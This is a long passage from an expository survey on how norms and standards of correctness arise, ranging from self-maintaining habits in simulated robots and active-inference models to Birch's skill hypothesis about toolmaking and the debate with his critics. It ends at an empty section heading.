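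In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that norms and errors arise from the way sensorimotor patterns depend on one another. Playing a fast passage on the violin, for example, depends on holding the instrument steady, so if the chin rest slips, the next movement goes wrong. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three requirements for agency do not mention being alive, which leaves open whether a machine with the right kind of habits could meet them.

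Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, simulated robots whose habits persist only because the robots keep performing them. They compare this to a path worn across grass. The more people walk on it, the less grass grows there and the more inviting the path becomes.

The robot's controller keeps a record of what the robot has done. Each entry, or node, holds a set of sensor readings and motor speeds and the direction in which they were changing at the time. If the robot comes back to a similar state, nearby nodes push its motors to change as they did before, and also pull it towards states it has often been in. Each node has a weight, w, that determines how much influence it has:

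dw/dt = −1 + 10d

Here d measures how close the robot's current state is to the node. It is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A node therefore keeps its weight only if d averages at least 0.1 over time. If the robot doesn't visit a node for 1,000 units of simulated time, the node's influence falls to about 15 per cent of its original value. The model has no reward and no goal for the robot to reach.

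In the simplest experiment, the robot could move only along a line with a lamp on it. For 20 time units, a training program drove it back and forth on one side of the lamp. When the program stopped and the controller took over, the robot kept moving at about the same speed and distance from the lamp. Egbert and Barandiaran then moved it back to its starting point, and it soon resumed the same movement.

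A further experiment used a robot with two wheels and two light sensors on a flat surface. Some robots were trained to drive straight to a lamp, some to approach it with a wiggle, and some to avoid it, and all were moved to random places every 50 time units. The robots kept to what they had learned, including the wiggle, for longer than the original nodes could have lasted without reinforcement, because the behaviour kept refreshing the record that produced it.

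Finally, Egbert and Barandiaran skipped the training and filled the controller with 5,000 randomly generated nodes. The robot still settled into repeated patterns, such as driving round the lamp in a square with rounded corners. They sorted one robot's patterns into five groups by eye, and all five kept it within a fairly narrow range of distances from the lamp. Other random starts produced habits of staying away from the lamp. Some habits did not last. One robot circled in a tight loop that shifted slightly towards the lamp on each round, until the light was strong enough to activate a different set of nodes and another habit took over.

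The simulation shows that a pattern of behaviour can maintain itself without being instructed to, and that it depends on the robot's body and surroundings as well as its controller. If something blocks the movement for long enough, the nodes fade and the habit disappears. The habit is therefore precarious in a way that the synchronised swinging of two pendulums is not.

It is less clear that a robot makes a mistake when it leaves its usual path. The controller pulls it back, but just as strongly when the habit is secure as when it is close to dying out. A habit with fading nodes loses influence to its competitors just when it most needs support, the reverse of what Di Paolo's adaptivity requires. Egbert and Barandiaran say that they have not yet explored in detail how well habits can adapt to protect themselves, and they leave open whether a single habit is enough for autonomy or a whole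 network is needed. The circling robot's change to another habit was drift, because nothing had counted against the old one.

Habits give enactivists a better answer about the lift than metabolism could. Standing apart helps riders look away from one another, which makes it easier to share a small cabin without talking. A rider who crowds the newcomer disrupts a set of habits that support one another. But this explains only why crowding is disruptive, and it applies equally to a rider who starts a friendly conversation.

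### Is any simple system guided by value?

*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), an article in the journal Adaptive Behavior, argues for a stricter test, under which behaviour is normatively guided only if a present difference between better and worse helps produce it. It is not enough for behaviour to turn out well by accident, or because evolution once favoured it. People often meet this condition through felt preferences, as when someone shifts in a chair out of vague discomfort, with no idea which position would be best. The article compares three minimal models to examine whether something comparable can exist without consciousness.

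One is Barandiaran and Egbert's cell, whose chemistry sets a standard that has no effect on how it swims.

The next model is a physical experiment in which De Bari, Dixon and colleagues put metal beads in a thin layer of oil and applied a high voltage, 26,000 volts in one set-up. The beads drew together into a tree-like structure. It grew, repaired itself after damage, moved towards sources of energy, changed shape to get round obstacles and swept back and forth over the oil to collect electric charge. It would look very much like a foraging animal to someone who did not know about the voltage.

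A simpler explanation for the tree's behaviour is that the structure tends to move into states that use up the electrical energy faster, and in this dish those are also states in which it survives. On this explanation, its survival is a by-product. The experimenters chose the voltage, the oil and the size of the dish, which all help determine where this tendency leads. The article leaves open whether the tree is an individual that could have a norm.

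The last model is the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's "autogen", a hypothetical system of two chemical processes. In one, molecules speed up one another's production. In the other, a by-product of these reactions forms a shell that keeps the molecules together. If the shell breaks, the reactions start again and build a new one. Each process stops the other from running down, so the system's own organisation directs it towards survival, without an experimenter choosing the conditions. But the autogen can do little except repair itself. While intact, it does not move about or choose between better and worse conditions. Deacon relies on natural selection to explain why systems with the right combination of processes became common.

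The article itself proposes that a simple organism could follow its norms by proxy, tracking something that usually goes with survival, such as sugar, without sensing its overall chances of survival. Following the proxy must roughly amount to following the organism's own normative field, and the organism's own self-maintaining processes must direct the tracking. The beads seem to follow a suitable proxy but may fail the second condition. The simulated cell fails it because its modellers added the swimming separately. A bacterium that steered by its metabolism would come closer to meeting both conditions.

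This greatly lowers the demands on a theory of simple norms, since no organism could sense everything that affects its survival. It also means an organism can respond correctly to its proxy and still be in danger. Whether that counts as a mistake for the organism depends on whether anything in it registers the danger, which the two conditions do not guarantee.

### Is staying alive the only norm?

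Critics object that an account based on viability can produce only one norm, which is to stay alive. Even that norm gives rather little guidance. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the normative field is zero inside the viable region, so the norm requires no action from a cell there, whether it is barely safe or flourishing. Barrett asks whether a "purely proscriptive" normativity, which forbids some things without recommending any, can be enough.

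Enactivists can answer that real organisms have more than one way to be viable. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest that a more complex creature might have several viable regions separated by precarious ones, with different ways of acting well in each. Habits and social groups may also maintain themselves, and each has its own conditions for continuing. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes a progression from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. On this view, the violinist is subject to standards for her body, her playing and her quartet, and these standards can conflict.

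This gives many norms, but as *The Challenge of Normativity* points out, they all concern the endurance of something that already exists. Suppose the violinist considers giving up music to study medicine. Her present habits would not survive the change, so by their standards it would be a failure. It might be a success by the standards of the habits she would form as a doctor, but she does not have those yet. Neither set of habits gives her a reason to change from one to the other, and revision requires such a reason. Some enactivists have looked for norms for transformation in the work of the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who wrote about how individuals come into being, but they have not yet worked out what these norms would be.

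### Habits that harm

If a habit sets a standard by sustaining itself, then smoking sets one too, since each cigarette makes the next more likely and the habit can organise a good part of a smoker's day. The same problem would arise for Egbert and Barandiaran's robots if the lamp were the only place they could charge. The robot that had learned to avoid light would run out of power, but its controller would reinforce the avoidance exactly as it reinforces approach in the others.

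Egbert and Barandiaran accept that habits can help or harm the organism that has them, and that some habits support each other while others compete. An enactivist can therefore say that smoking is good for the smoking habit but bad for the smoker's lungs, and perhaps for her habit of running. They also planned to give their robots internal variables such as blood sugar to study how unhealthy habits form and how to turn them into healthy ones, particularly for people managing diabetes.

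This reply works well when a habit undermines other things the agent depends on. Someone whose smoking makes her running worse has a reason to stop that comes from within her own way of life. The reply works less well when a person's habits support one another. A heavy drinker may have friends who drink, a job in a bar and evenings he would not know how to fill otherwise. The harm to his body is still a reason against drinking, but the account has no rule for deciding between his body and his way of life. The rider who enjoys unsettling strangers is an even harder case, because his habit need not harm him and other people's discomfort strengthens it. The other riders have a complaint, but nothing in his own self-maintenance obliges him to listen to them.

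### Whose norm is it?

McGann asks whether agency is an essential feature of certain systems or something that observers ascribe to them. The same question arises for norms. Barandiaran and Egbert call the norms in their cell model "virtual" because nothing in the cell's present state specifies them. They are facts about what would happen to the cell under various conditions, and a modeller had to work them out. Deacon has a related worry about autonomy. A set of processes may really depend on one another, but perhaps only an observer can see that together they make up an individual.

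Barandiaran and Egbert have a good answer to part of this. An observer works out the limits of viability but does not choose them. The cell would die at a food level of 1.0 even if a modeller decided that was enough. By contrast, the thermostat's owner chooses its standard.

However, something can be bad for an agent without being a mistake from the agent's own point of view. *The Challenge of Normativity* gives the example of radiation, which people should avoid but cannot feel. Someone who walks through a contaminated building without a radiation detector is seriously harming herself, but she senses no reason to turn back. The simulated cell also cannot sense the state of its own metabolism.

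A cell that steered by its metabolism would at least partly escape this objection. Its own decline would make it change direction, so the standard would affect its behaviour whether or not anyone was watching. That is closer to a normative commitment than anything the thermostat does. But the cell, like the newcomer in the small lift model, would respond to its present state without treating an earlier move as an error.

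An agent whose norms come only from self-maintenance could not revise its standard, although the standard might change. Barandiaran and Egbert note that animals gradually exposed to a poison can come to tolerate doses that would have killed them at the start. What is bad for such an animal, and so what it needs to avoid, has changed because its body adjusted. The old limit was not wrong, and the animal did not give it up for a reason.

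## Standards of correct performance in skilled action

Skilled people constantly treat some of their own moves as mistakes, which the simulated cell and the habit-driven robots never did. A tailor sees that the sleeve he has just pinned is too short and pins it again, and a violinist winces at her own flat note before anyone else in the quartet reacts. Neither has time to deliberate, and neither could write the standard down in full. Philosophers have explained this ability in two ways. On one account, experts belong to a practice with its own standards and feel a tension when their work falls short. On the other, the standard is part of each expert's internal model of the task.

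### Directed discontent

*Situated normativity* builds on Wittgenstein's examples of tailors and architects absorbed in their work. In one example, an architect's directed discontent with a door makes him correct it on the spot. Because he is discontented with this particular door and feels that it should be higher, Rietveld treats the discontent as part of his action rather than a judgment of the result. He argues that experts depend on such reactions to get things right without reflection.

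Discontent alone can't make the architect right, since he might have a quirk that makes him dislike good doors. Rietveld deals with this through Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule "blindly", without being able to give reasons. He says correctness depends on the person reliably taking part in a communal custom. On this view, the standard for doors belongs to the practice of building, and a trained architect is sensitive to it through his discontent. This seems to leave little room for a standard that only one person has ever held.

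To study the reaction experimentally, Klaassen and colleagues asked what happens in the first few hundred milliseconds. They propose that valence, the bare sense that something is good or bad, is a precursor of directed discontent. If so, the architect may feel that something is wrong before he knows that the problem is the height.

### Optimal grip and disattunement

*Levels and Norm-Development* (Sepúlveda-Pedro, 2020) quotes a related idea from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty about looking at a painting in a gallery. Every painting has a distance from which a viewer sees it best. Merleau-Ponty describes the viewer's actual distance as "a tension that oscillates around a norm", and the viewer steps back and forth until the tension eases. Rietveld and his colleagues call this the tendency towards an optimal grip, and find it in skilled action generally.

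An affordance is a possibility for action that the surroundings offer. The term "skilled intentionality" refers to an expert's responsiveness to the affordances that matter at the moment. A tailor's workshop offers cutting, chalking and pressing to anyone with the training, but when a sleeve hangs badly, the pins stand out to the tailor.

Bruineberg and colleagues restate this in terms of free energy, which they interpret as a measure of disattunement between what goes on inside an organism and what goes on around it. An animal may feel the disattunement as a tension, or as something to improve. Someone who is too hot finds a cold shower inviting, though she normally wouldn't. Her bodily state makes some actions attractive without her first having to work out the state of the world and consult a list of goals. Taking the shower reduces the tension.

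Bruineberg and colleagues criticise Hohwy's version of the theory that the brain minimises prediction error. A person falling downstairs could predict her own fall with very little error. To explain why her brain should treat the fall as unlikely and fight it, Hohwy has to assume that she has the goal of staying upright. Bruineberg and colleagues think the organism's basic concern with improving its grip on its environment explains where such goals come from.

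The concept of disattunement works best where the body determines what a good grip would be. In one example, an internal mechanism holds body temperature at 38 degrees, although the body's enzymes work best at 37. The mechanism meets its target, but the target is wrong, and this harms the organism over time. No such biological standard applies to the tailor's sleeve. A sleeve that ends two centimetres above the wrist threatens nobody's survival, and it may be exactly right in another decade. To say that the tailor cut it wrongly, we have to appeal to the customs of tailoring, which disattunement does not supply.

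### The case against stored motor commands

In *Embodied skillful performance*, Hipólito, Baltieri and colleagues (2021) use the term "instructionism" for the view that an expert's brain stores instructions for performing a skill correctly. They find this view in optimal motor control theory, a standard way of modelling movement.

In an optimal control model of the tailor reaching for his chalk, a controller selects the movement whose result would be closest to what he wants. It then translates a position in the room into a motor command that contracts particular muscles in his arm. A copy of the command goes to a forward model, which predicts what the movement will feel and look like. A state estimator combines this prediction with the actual sensations to estimate where the hand is, and the controller uses the estimate to choose what to do next.

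Hipólito and colleagues object to separating the controller from the rest of the system. Engineers can design an estimator and a controller separately without losing performance only under strict conditions, including linear dynamics and a particular kind of random noise, and living bodies often don't meet these conditions. Standard models with this separation also don't allow for actions taken to reduce uncertainty, yet a tailor often tugs at a cloth just to find out how it will hang.

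They also object to scoring states with a single number. A system that only moved towards higher scores would stop once it reached the highest one, whereas much skilled movement cycles through equally good states. A drummer's sticks, for instance, have no final position to reach. This objection is weaker than the first, because a modeller could score whole rhythms instead of single positions.

Active inference replaces the controller and its cost function with one generative model that predicts the sensations a successful action would produce. When a tailor reaches for his chalk, his model predicts the feel of his hand at the chalk. His hand is not there yet, so the prediction is in error, and he removes the error by moving. The model does not list the muscle contractions in advance.

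Hipólito and colleagues also point to choking, when experts who attend closely to their own movements fail at something they have mastered. Choking is good evidence against conscious instructions but weaker evidence against motor commands, which nobody thinks are conscious.

Even if Hipólito and colleagues are right about the commands, their account still relies on a standard, which is now the expectation that the seam will lie straight. This expectation replaces the low cost assigned to straight seams and plays the same role as the prior preferences in the lift example. They add that they do not assume organisms themselves use the generative models in the theory. That makes the theory easier to defend, but if only the theorist has the model, it is unclear in what sense the tailor himself has the expectation that makes a crooked seam wrong.

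### The skill hypothesis

In *The Skilful Origins of Human Normative Cognition*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch starts from the individual expert. His skill hypothesis holds that people guide complex motor skills and crafts by internally represented norms of correct performance. It also holds that this capacity evolved because it helped our ancestors standardise, learn and teach such skills, above all toolmaking.

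Birch's main example is a flint knapper, who makes stone tools by striking flakes off a core. Every stone is different, so she can't succeed by repeating a routine. She has to foresee how each stone will break and adjust. Birch explains this ability with a control model, an idea he takes from work by the philosopher Wayne Christensen and colleagues on competitive mountain bikers. The model represents causes and effects in the task. For the knapper, it links the force and location of a strike to the way the flint will split and the sound it will make.

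A flint knapper's internal model predicts how a strike will go, and the strike can depart from the prediction. If the flint makes a duller sound than she expected, the strike feels wrong to her, and the feeling concerns a particular part of what she did. Birch uses Rietveld's term "directed discontent" for this feeling. The norm consists in the whole pattern of mismatches that would make her uneasy, so she need not represent a rule such as "strike at 70 degrees". An expert reacts to very small mismatches, and Birch describes training as the tuning of these reactions.

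So far this is compatible with much of what Hipólito and colleagues say, since the knapper also acts on predicted sensations. Birch's account conflicts more deeply with Rietveld's. Birch's knapper could in principle be the only person who has ever held her standard, whereas for Rietveld, a reaction with no custom behind it would hardly count as correct.

The evolutionary argument begins with Acheulean handaxes, teardrop-shaped stone tools worked on both faces. Those from about 700,000 to 250,000 years ago tend to be thinner and more symmetrical than earlier ones. Brain scans of modern people making such tools, or judging how to make them, show activity in areas involved in planning and controlling sequences of actions. Birch grants that these studies do not directly test for control models.

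He then asks what our ancestors gained from a shared technique. At one site in India, toolmakers seem to have roughed out cleavers in one place and finished them in another, which suggests that different people did the two jobs. Someone roughing out a cleaver may not know which small variations would make it impossible to finish. If she simply feels that departures from the group's way are wrong, she and the finisher can coordinate without learning each other's jobs.

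A toolmaker might follow her group's way only because it is useful, which would make it a goal rather than a norm. Birch replies that toolmaking takes years to master and that distant benefits are unlikely to have kept anyone practising that long. He conjectures that natural selection favoured people who enjoyed improving for its own sake and disliked falling short.

Teaching then led toolmakers to apply the standard to others as well as themselves. Knapping is dangerous, especially for the hands. An adult who compares a child's movements with her own control model can foresee a bad strike and step in before it happens, perhaps with a mild punishment.

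On Birch's account, people later used the same capacity for other things. After a hunt, people divide the carcass, and "our way" of carving it could have become a norm of fairness. Rituals, which require people to dance or make music in the group's way, could have led to norms of kinship. These norms are often abstract. Many societies, for example, allow people to marry a child of their mother's brother but not a child of their mother's sister. A dancer who knew where to go and whom to dance with could have ended up beside a permitted partner without understanding the rule. This is the most speculative step in the account, and we have no record of a kinship norm that started as a skill.

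### Testing the hypothesis

Birch lists nine predictions, five about psychology and four about the ethnographic and archaeological records. If control models guide experts, a distracting mental task should make their performance worse in difficult conditions. A task that involves norms, such as judging how badly someone has behaved, should have a larger effect than an equally hard task that doesn't. People who can explain their adjustments in a skill should also be better at explaining their moral intuitions, and those who feel most ashamed of a botched performance should feel most ashamed of breaking a social norm.

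The prediction about distracting tasks that involve norms is the most informative, because few other theories imply it. The correlations would be easier to explain in other ways, because articulate people tend to explain most things well and a person prone to shame may feel it about everything.

Birch predicts that the archaeological record will show norms of technique to be at least as old as norms of ritual, fairness and kinship, and that a clear advance in toolmaking will precede an advance in other norms. But we should expect to find evidence of technique first even if ritual is older, because stone survives for a million years and a dance leaves no trace. When he published the hypothesis, Birch acknowledged that it had not yet received serious empirical attention.

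### Apes, bees and two kinds of error

In *If Skill is Normative, Then Norms are Everywhere*, Andrews and Westra (2021) accept that skill involves norms but doubt that this is special to humans. Birch had suggested that chimpanzees who fish for army ants with sticks only choose among a few fixed techniques, according to what they can see. Andrews and Westra reply that this underrates the chimpanzees. Young chimpanzees take years to learn the skill and risk painful bites in the process. The sticks average 66 centimetres, but a chimpanzee that sweeps the ants off with its hand needs a longer one than a chimpanzee that puts the stick straight to its mouth. Chimpanzees also have to judge where to stand or hang at each new nest.

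Andrews and Westra extend the argument to honeybees. Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to fly home from a feeder and released them elsewhere. The bees first flew in the direction that would have led home from the feeder. After a few hundred metres, they began to search, and then flew straight to the hive. They had apparently registered a mismatch between their map and the landscape and corrected their course. Andrews and Westra conclude that any animal that can do this, and can also feel that something is wrong, has the capacities it needs to be guided by norms.

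Birch (2021), in *Refining the Skill Hypothesis*, is willing to credit chimpanzees with more capacity for normative cognition, which would mean that the capacity evolved earlier. A bee may end up off course because it failed to correct for the wind, which is a fault in its performance, or because the wind changed in a way it did not predict. Birch thinks an agent has a norm of performance only if it registers this difference, traces the fault to something in its technique, and feels pressure to change it. He knows of no evidence that bees do this, but he does not rule it out.

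The condition improves the hypothesis because an ordinary prediction error shows only that expectation and outcome differ, not which was at fault. It would also exclude the newcomer in the small lift model, who could not tell her own bad choice from bad luck. The condition suggests an experiment, too. If bees returned to the same course after an unpredicted gust but changed their technique after a miscalculation, the case for bee norms would be much stronger.

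### Does a norm need a partner?

The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2021), in *Norms Require Not Just Technical Skill and Social Learning, but Real Cooperation*, objects that Birch's solitary toolmaker has no norms at all. A chimpanzee cracking nuts with a stone listens to each blow to learn whether the nut is ready. It has a complex skill and a goal, but Tomasello says its "norm" is simply the outcome it has in mind, as in any goal-directed behaviour.

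Tomasello also asks why only humans went further. Birch relies on motives such as helping relatives and keeping a good reputation, but Tomasello thinks chimpanzees have equally strong reasons for both. In his own account, early humans had to forage together, so partners formed a joint goal and a shared idea of how anyone in a given role should act. These role ideals were the first norms. Conformity to a whole group's ways came much later, within the past 200,000 years.

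Birch agrees that people have joint skills but thinks Tomasello overstates what partners must know about each other's roles. In a jazz band, the saxophonist has to listen and respond to the drummer, but she doesn't need to know what excellent drumming involves. The drummer only has to play in a way she can coordinate with. Chimpanzees may be able to regulate their own performance yet lack the ability or motivation to correct others'.

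The jazz band is a good counterexample to the claim that partners must share a full picture of each role. But the saxophonist still expects something of the drummer, such as a beat she can follow, and he knows she expects it, which is a minimal version of Tomasello's role ideal. The dispute also depends partly on what "norm" means, because Tomasello requires a norm to go beyond one individual's preferences. His description in terms of outcomes would be enough for a lone knapper whose only complaint about an axe was that it wouldn't cut, but it would be hard to apply to one who threw away a usable axe because its edge was clumsy.

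### Seconds or years

Kim Sterelny (2021), in *The Skill Hypothesis*, accepts that norms and skill are linked but doubts that norms play much of a role in moment-to-moment action. In his example, he is walking down rough steps in the bush when he puts his foot down, finds no firm ground, and adjusts. The mismatch feels wrong, but he does not reproach himself, and a horse could probably do the same. He might well reproach himself later if he had known the path was unstable and had left his stick at home.

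For Sterelny, norms therefore appear in longer-term choices. A cricketer who knows the ball is keeping low decides to play forward. Sterelny himself became annoyed at drifting into poor chess positions against one type of opening, so he began practising a particular defence. He also thinks pride in doing well matters at least as much as discontent. He quotes a report from India of two boys, aged 10 and 11, who spent three days trying to improve their traps without asking for help from the experienced trappers who walked past.

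Birch replies that a slip can feel like an error of performance even in walking or grasping a cup, and that people can do both in ways others approve or disapprove of. He says it is an open question in the study of skill whether control extends to each movement. The philosopher David Papineau thinks experts choose a broad strategy and then execute it automatically, while Christensen and colleagues think experts also adjust deliberately to individual obstacles. Birch would accept whatever view further evidence supports.

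Sterelny is probably right that a stumble is poor evidence of a norm. His account of his chess is much better evidence, because he looked back at his play, judged it bad and changed how he practised. The difference does not depend on how long this takes, since a violinist can hear a flat note, blame her finger and correct it within a second, and this would meet Birch's conditions just as well.

Sterelny has a more serious objection to the evolutionary story. At the sites with the best evidence, most but not all toolmakers used the same technique. Copying the best or most respected maker would produce that pattern even if nobody minded how others worked. He also doubts that people who knew one another well would care about a neighbour's odd way of thinning a stone. They would care if someone's fidgeting during an ambush left the whole group hungry, so he suggests that norms first spread to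 other people through hunting.

Birch concedes that hunting may explain the intensity of shame and anger, but he is more interested in how precisely people direct milder feelings at details of technique. This leaves the objection about copying largely unanswered, because people could have made handaxes in a uniform style either because they held one another to a norm or only because they had learned from the same few makers.

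### The rider who rides badly on purpose

Peter Railton (2021), in *Normative Guidance, Evaluative Guidance, and Skill*, questions the first step of the argument. A control model represents causes and effects, and it is mistaken when its predictions are wrong. When an action fails to meet a standard, however, the mistake is in the action rather than the standard. Railton doesn't see how a description of what would happen could imply what ought to happen.

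Suppose a mountain biker approaches a flat bend with a radius of 10 metres, on dirt where the coefficient of friction is 0.6. Her tyres will start to slide at about √(0.6 × 9.8 × 10), or 7.7 metres per second. If she wants a smooth ride, entering at 8.5 is a mistake. But Railton imagines a rider whose critics call her too careful, and who decides to show them the wildest ride she can survive. She wants to skid, so for her, entering at 7 is a mistake. Both riders rely on the same sliding speed, which doesn't determine how fast either of them should enter the bend. Railton concludes that the standard lies in the goal or ideal that the rider uses the model to pursue.

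He also thinks a standard of correctness would be too crude to guide action. A beginner copying a master's handaxe will fail to match it for years, so she learns very little from knowing that an attempt is incorrect. She needs to notice which strikes bring her closer and which take her further away. Two bikers can also tie for first place with quite different lines and braking, which is evidence against a single right way to ride.

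Birch's reply is easy to test. If the norm is in the control model, it should operate regardless of what the rider wants. Someone who deliberately rides clumsily to avoid embarrassing a weaker companion should still feel a pull to ride properly. If interviews with experts showed that they feel no such pull, Birch would accept that the norm lies in the goal or ideal. He thinks the resulting theory would be attractive and bring him closer to Tomasello, but he still considers his original version viable.

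Even if riders reported the pull, Birch would need to show that it came from a norm. The habit-driven robots also had a pull towards what they had done before, and they made no mistakes by their own standards. A cyclist who moves to a country where people drive on the left has to resist a strong pull to the right, but she doesn't think keeping left is wrong. Birch would need riders to say that clumsy riding felt like bad riding, not just unfamiliar riding.

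Railton accepts that missing a goal is not the same as breaking a norm, as the example of the wildebeest at the dry watering hole showed. He says that norms arise once a creature takes a standard as an ideal to live up to. This is a more plausible source for the standard, but his version still does not explain how anyone comes to adopt one ideal rather than another.

### What practice changes

Practice improves the means to an end. The knapper learns where to strike and the chess player learns a better defence, but the knapper still wants a good axe and the chess player still wants to win. If Railton is right, most of what we call becoming skilled consists of acquiring a better model of causes and effects, which the expert can use for whatever she is trying to achieve.

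If Birch is right that training also adjusts when learners feel dissatisfied with their work, practice changes something in the standard too. Suppose an apprentice knapper notices nothing wrong until an edge strays by five millimetres, but ten years later is bothered by an error of one millimetre. She now judges her early axes to be bad work, which is one sign of revision. But perhaps nothing ever counted against the old tolerance, and she only learned to see smaller faults. It would be revision if axes with a four-millimetre wobble had kept failing in use and she had become stricter for that reason.

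Practice can also show the knapper that the model she was copying was not the best. Railton points out that a learner shouldn't treat a better-than-expected result as just another error. Suppose the knapper makes an axe with a thinner edge than her master's, and it cuts better. If her only standard were to match the master's axe, she would have to count this as a failure. But if she wants the axe for cutting, she has discovered a better edge and has a reason to change her idea of a good axe. She can revise that idea because she holds it for the sake of cutting well. Her practice with the new edge isn't evidence against that aim, which she used to judge the edge.

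A craft's aims can also change. Skilled intentionality allows for this because what counts as a good grip can shift with a person's interests, the materials and the customs of the time. Sepúlveda-Pedro objects that it still treats the individual as attuning to standards that a group has already established. He argues that past norms are a background that makes new norms possible, and that people keep reshaping this background as they act. This view fits the history of tailoring better than the idea of a fixed custom does, but it also implies that norms can drift as easily as people can revise them.

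Suppose Wittgenstein's architect spends ten years designing houses with tall doors, and now the doors he used to build look too low. He may have watched people stoop under them and decided that he had been wrong, or he may just have grown used to tall doors. He would feel the same discontent at a low door in both cases, so he can't learn from the feeling whether his judgment has improved.

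## Learning norms from other people

People learn most of their standards from one another, by watching what others do and how they react. But watching what others do reveals only a regularity. A newcomer who notices that strangers in a lift face the door has to take a further step to conclude that people ought to face the door. Some theorists explain this step by using active inference to describe how social expectations guide action. Others model it as inference about hidden rules.

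### A red light at four in the morning

*Regimes of Expectations* tries to explain behavior such as a pedestrian waiting at a red light at four in the morning, with no car in sight and nobody watching. A regime of expectations is the set of expectations about the world characteristic of a cultural group. Its members draw on it when they ask what "one" does in a situation, where "one" means a typical member of the community.

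The pedestrian could try to work out what other people expect of her, and what they expect her to expect of them, but this would take time and effort. Because people reliably stop at red, she can instead choose her action directly from the colour of the light, without inferring anything about traffic or other minds. The paper calls the colour's contribution to an action's value "deontic value", after the philosophical term for matters of duty.

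In the lift model, the newcomer turned her scores G into probabilities for her policies. With the precision γ set to 1, this amounts to ln P(π) = −G, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Deontic value adds one term for the cue, o:

ln P(π | o) = ln P(o | π) + ln P(π)

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, again without the constant. P(o | π) measures how closely the cue goes with the policy. Suppose that waiting at the empty crossing has a G of 1.2, because it wastes time, while walking across has a G of 0.2. On these scores alone, the pedestrian crosses 73 per cent of the time. Now suppose that in her experience the light is red on nine out of ten occasions when people wait, and on one in ten when they cross. The red light multiplies the odds of waiting by nine, so she now waits 77 per cent of the time, although the road is just as empty and she is in just as much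 of a hurry. (Other modellers represent legal rules as preferences that change with the context.)

To influence people, a cue has to resist change when they consult it. A traffic light that pedestrians could turn green whenever they liked would have little influence. *Regimes of Expectations* models this resistance by treating the surroundings as a learner that keeps counts of what has happened at each place. If passengers have queued by a certain pillar on three days out of four, one day of queuing elsewhere cuts the share from 75 per cent to 60. If they have queued there on 300 days out of 400, it falls only to 74.8 per cent. Each person who follows the cue therefore makes it more resistant to change and easier for the next person to learn.

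The paper does not simulate this process. It describes its model as purely theoretical and leaves simulations of many interacting agents to future work. As support, it cites published experiments on conformity. In one, by Morgan and colleagues (2012), people tended to side with a majority only if it was large enough and they doubted their own ability. This result fits a model in which cues matter most to uncertain agents. But it fits equally well with the explanation that people treated others' answers as evidence about the right answer, without any sense that they should conform.

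The formula also applies to behaviour that has nothing to do with duty. People reliably walk round a deep puddle, and the sight of one can prompt a detour without any thought. P(o | π) is high for puddles and detours, so the detour gets the same extra term as waiting at the red light, but someone in rubber boots who wades through has broken no norm. Limiting the formula to things that influence people because of what people collectively do, as traffic lights do, would exclude puddles. It would still include a trodden path across a field, and a walker who leaves the path hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

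### Learning from people or correcting them

People might object when someone crosses on red, but they are unlikely to object when someone wades through a puddle. Such objections are central to *From regularity to normativity*, a paper in the philosophy journal Synthese. It sets out to explain normative attitudes, which it understands as dispositions to reward people who conform and punish those who don't, even with something as mild as a frown.

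According to the article, people first learn what others regularly do, and their models come to predict it. When someone departs from this pattern, an observer may change the prediction or try to change the other person, depending largely on precision.

In the simple case where an agent's uncertainty follows bell-shaped curves, Bayes' rule moves its expectation part of the way towards what it observes. The fraction it moves is the precision of the observation divided by the sum of the precisions of the observation and the expectation. Suppose a rider expects strangers to stand 75 centimetres away and finds one at 50. If the observation is four times as precise as the expectation, the rider's expectation falls by 20 centimetres, to 55, leaving an error of 5. If the expectation is four times as precise as the observation, it falls by only 5 centimetres, to 70, and the rider can remove the remaining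 error of 20 only by acting, perhaps by stepping back or glaring at the stranger.

Over longer periods, the outcome also depends on how malleable the surroundings are. *From regularity to normativity* compares two paths to food. If a path stays hard to travel and the animal can easily eat elsewhere, it eventually changes its model and gives up on the path. If the path gets easier with use and the food is vital, the animal keeps using the path and so changes its surroundings.

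The same reasoning applies to people. A foreigner who has just moved to a large city meets thousands of transit riders who will not change for her. Their behavior is consistent evidence of the local norms, so she learns them. A man who has worked in a small office for twenty years has a firm expectation about how close people should stand. If one new colleague stands too close, the colleague will probably respond to a frown, so the man enforces the norm. This would explain how a custom can outlast the arrival of many people who do not share it.

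The colleague still needs a reason to care about a frown. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people copy others because they assume the others know better, from normative influence, where they copy others despite thinking them wrong. Theriault, Young and Feldman Barrett (2021) note that normative influence is usually explained by a desire for rewards such as approval, or a fear of punishment. They propose a "sense of should", a motivation to meet other people's expectations for its own sake. Conforming keeps the people around the new colleague predictable to him, because if he kept surprising them, they would revise their models of him and begin to behave in ways he did not expect.

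*From regularity to normativity* treats the sense of should as a complement to enforcement, because people who want to meet expectations are easier to correct. It argues that people can often find out what others expect just by watching them, as someone in an unfamiliar restaurant does when she copies the other customers. Theriault and colleagues think instead that finding this out usually involves inferring what is in other people's minds.

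### Private wishes and shared norms

People can punish one another for purely selfish reasons. A child who protests about cheating in a game she is playing, for example, might only want to win. Developmental psychologists therefore look for third-party enforcement, as when a child objects to cheating in a game between other people.

*From regularity to normativity* concedes that this distinction is hard to draw within active inference, because if people always benefit from predictable surroundings, the bystander also has an interest in the game. The article instead considers how widely an expectation must be shared to work. The school bully can use his fists to get the lunch money he expects, even if nobody else shares his expectation. The bystander's complaint works only because other people also expect players to follow the rules. If enough pupils started collecting money for the bully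 from one another, his private expectation would become a norm.

On this view, the difference between a private preference and a normative attitude is a matter of degree, and it depends on the group rather than on anything in an individual's head. The article counts this as an advantage because the view can explain third-party enforcement without a special mental faculty for norms. But the view gives the wrong result for dissenters. Suppose one girl thinks the payments are wrong, while all the other pupils enforce them. On the article's definition, she has only a preference, while the pupils who collect the money have normative attitudes. The same would be true of anyone who condemned an accepted practice before others agreed.

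### What young children enforce

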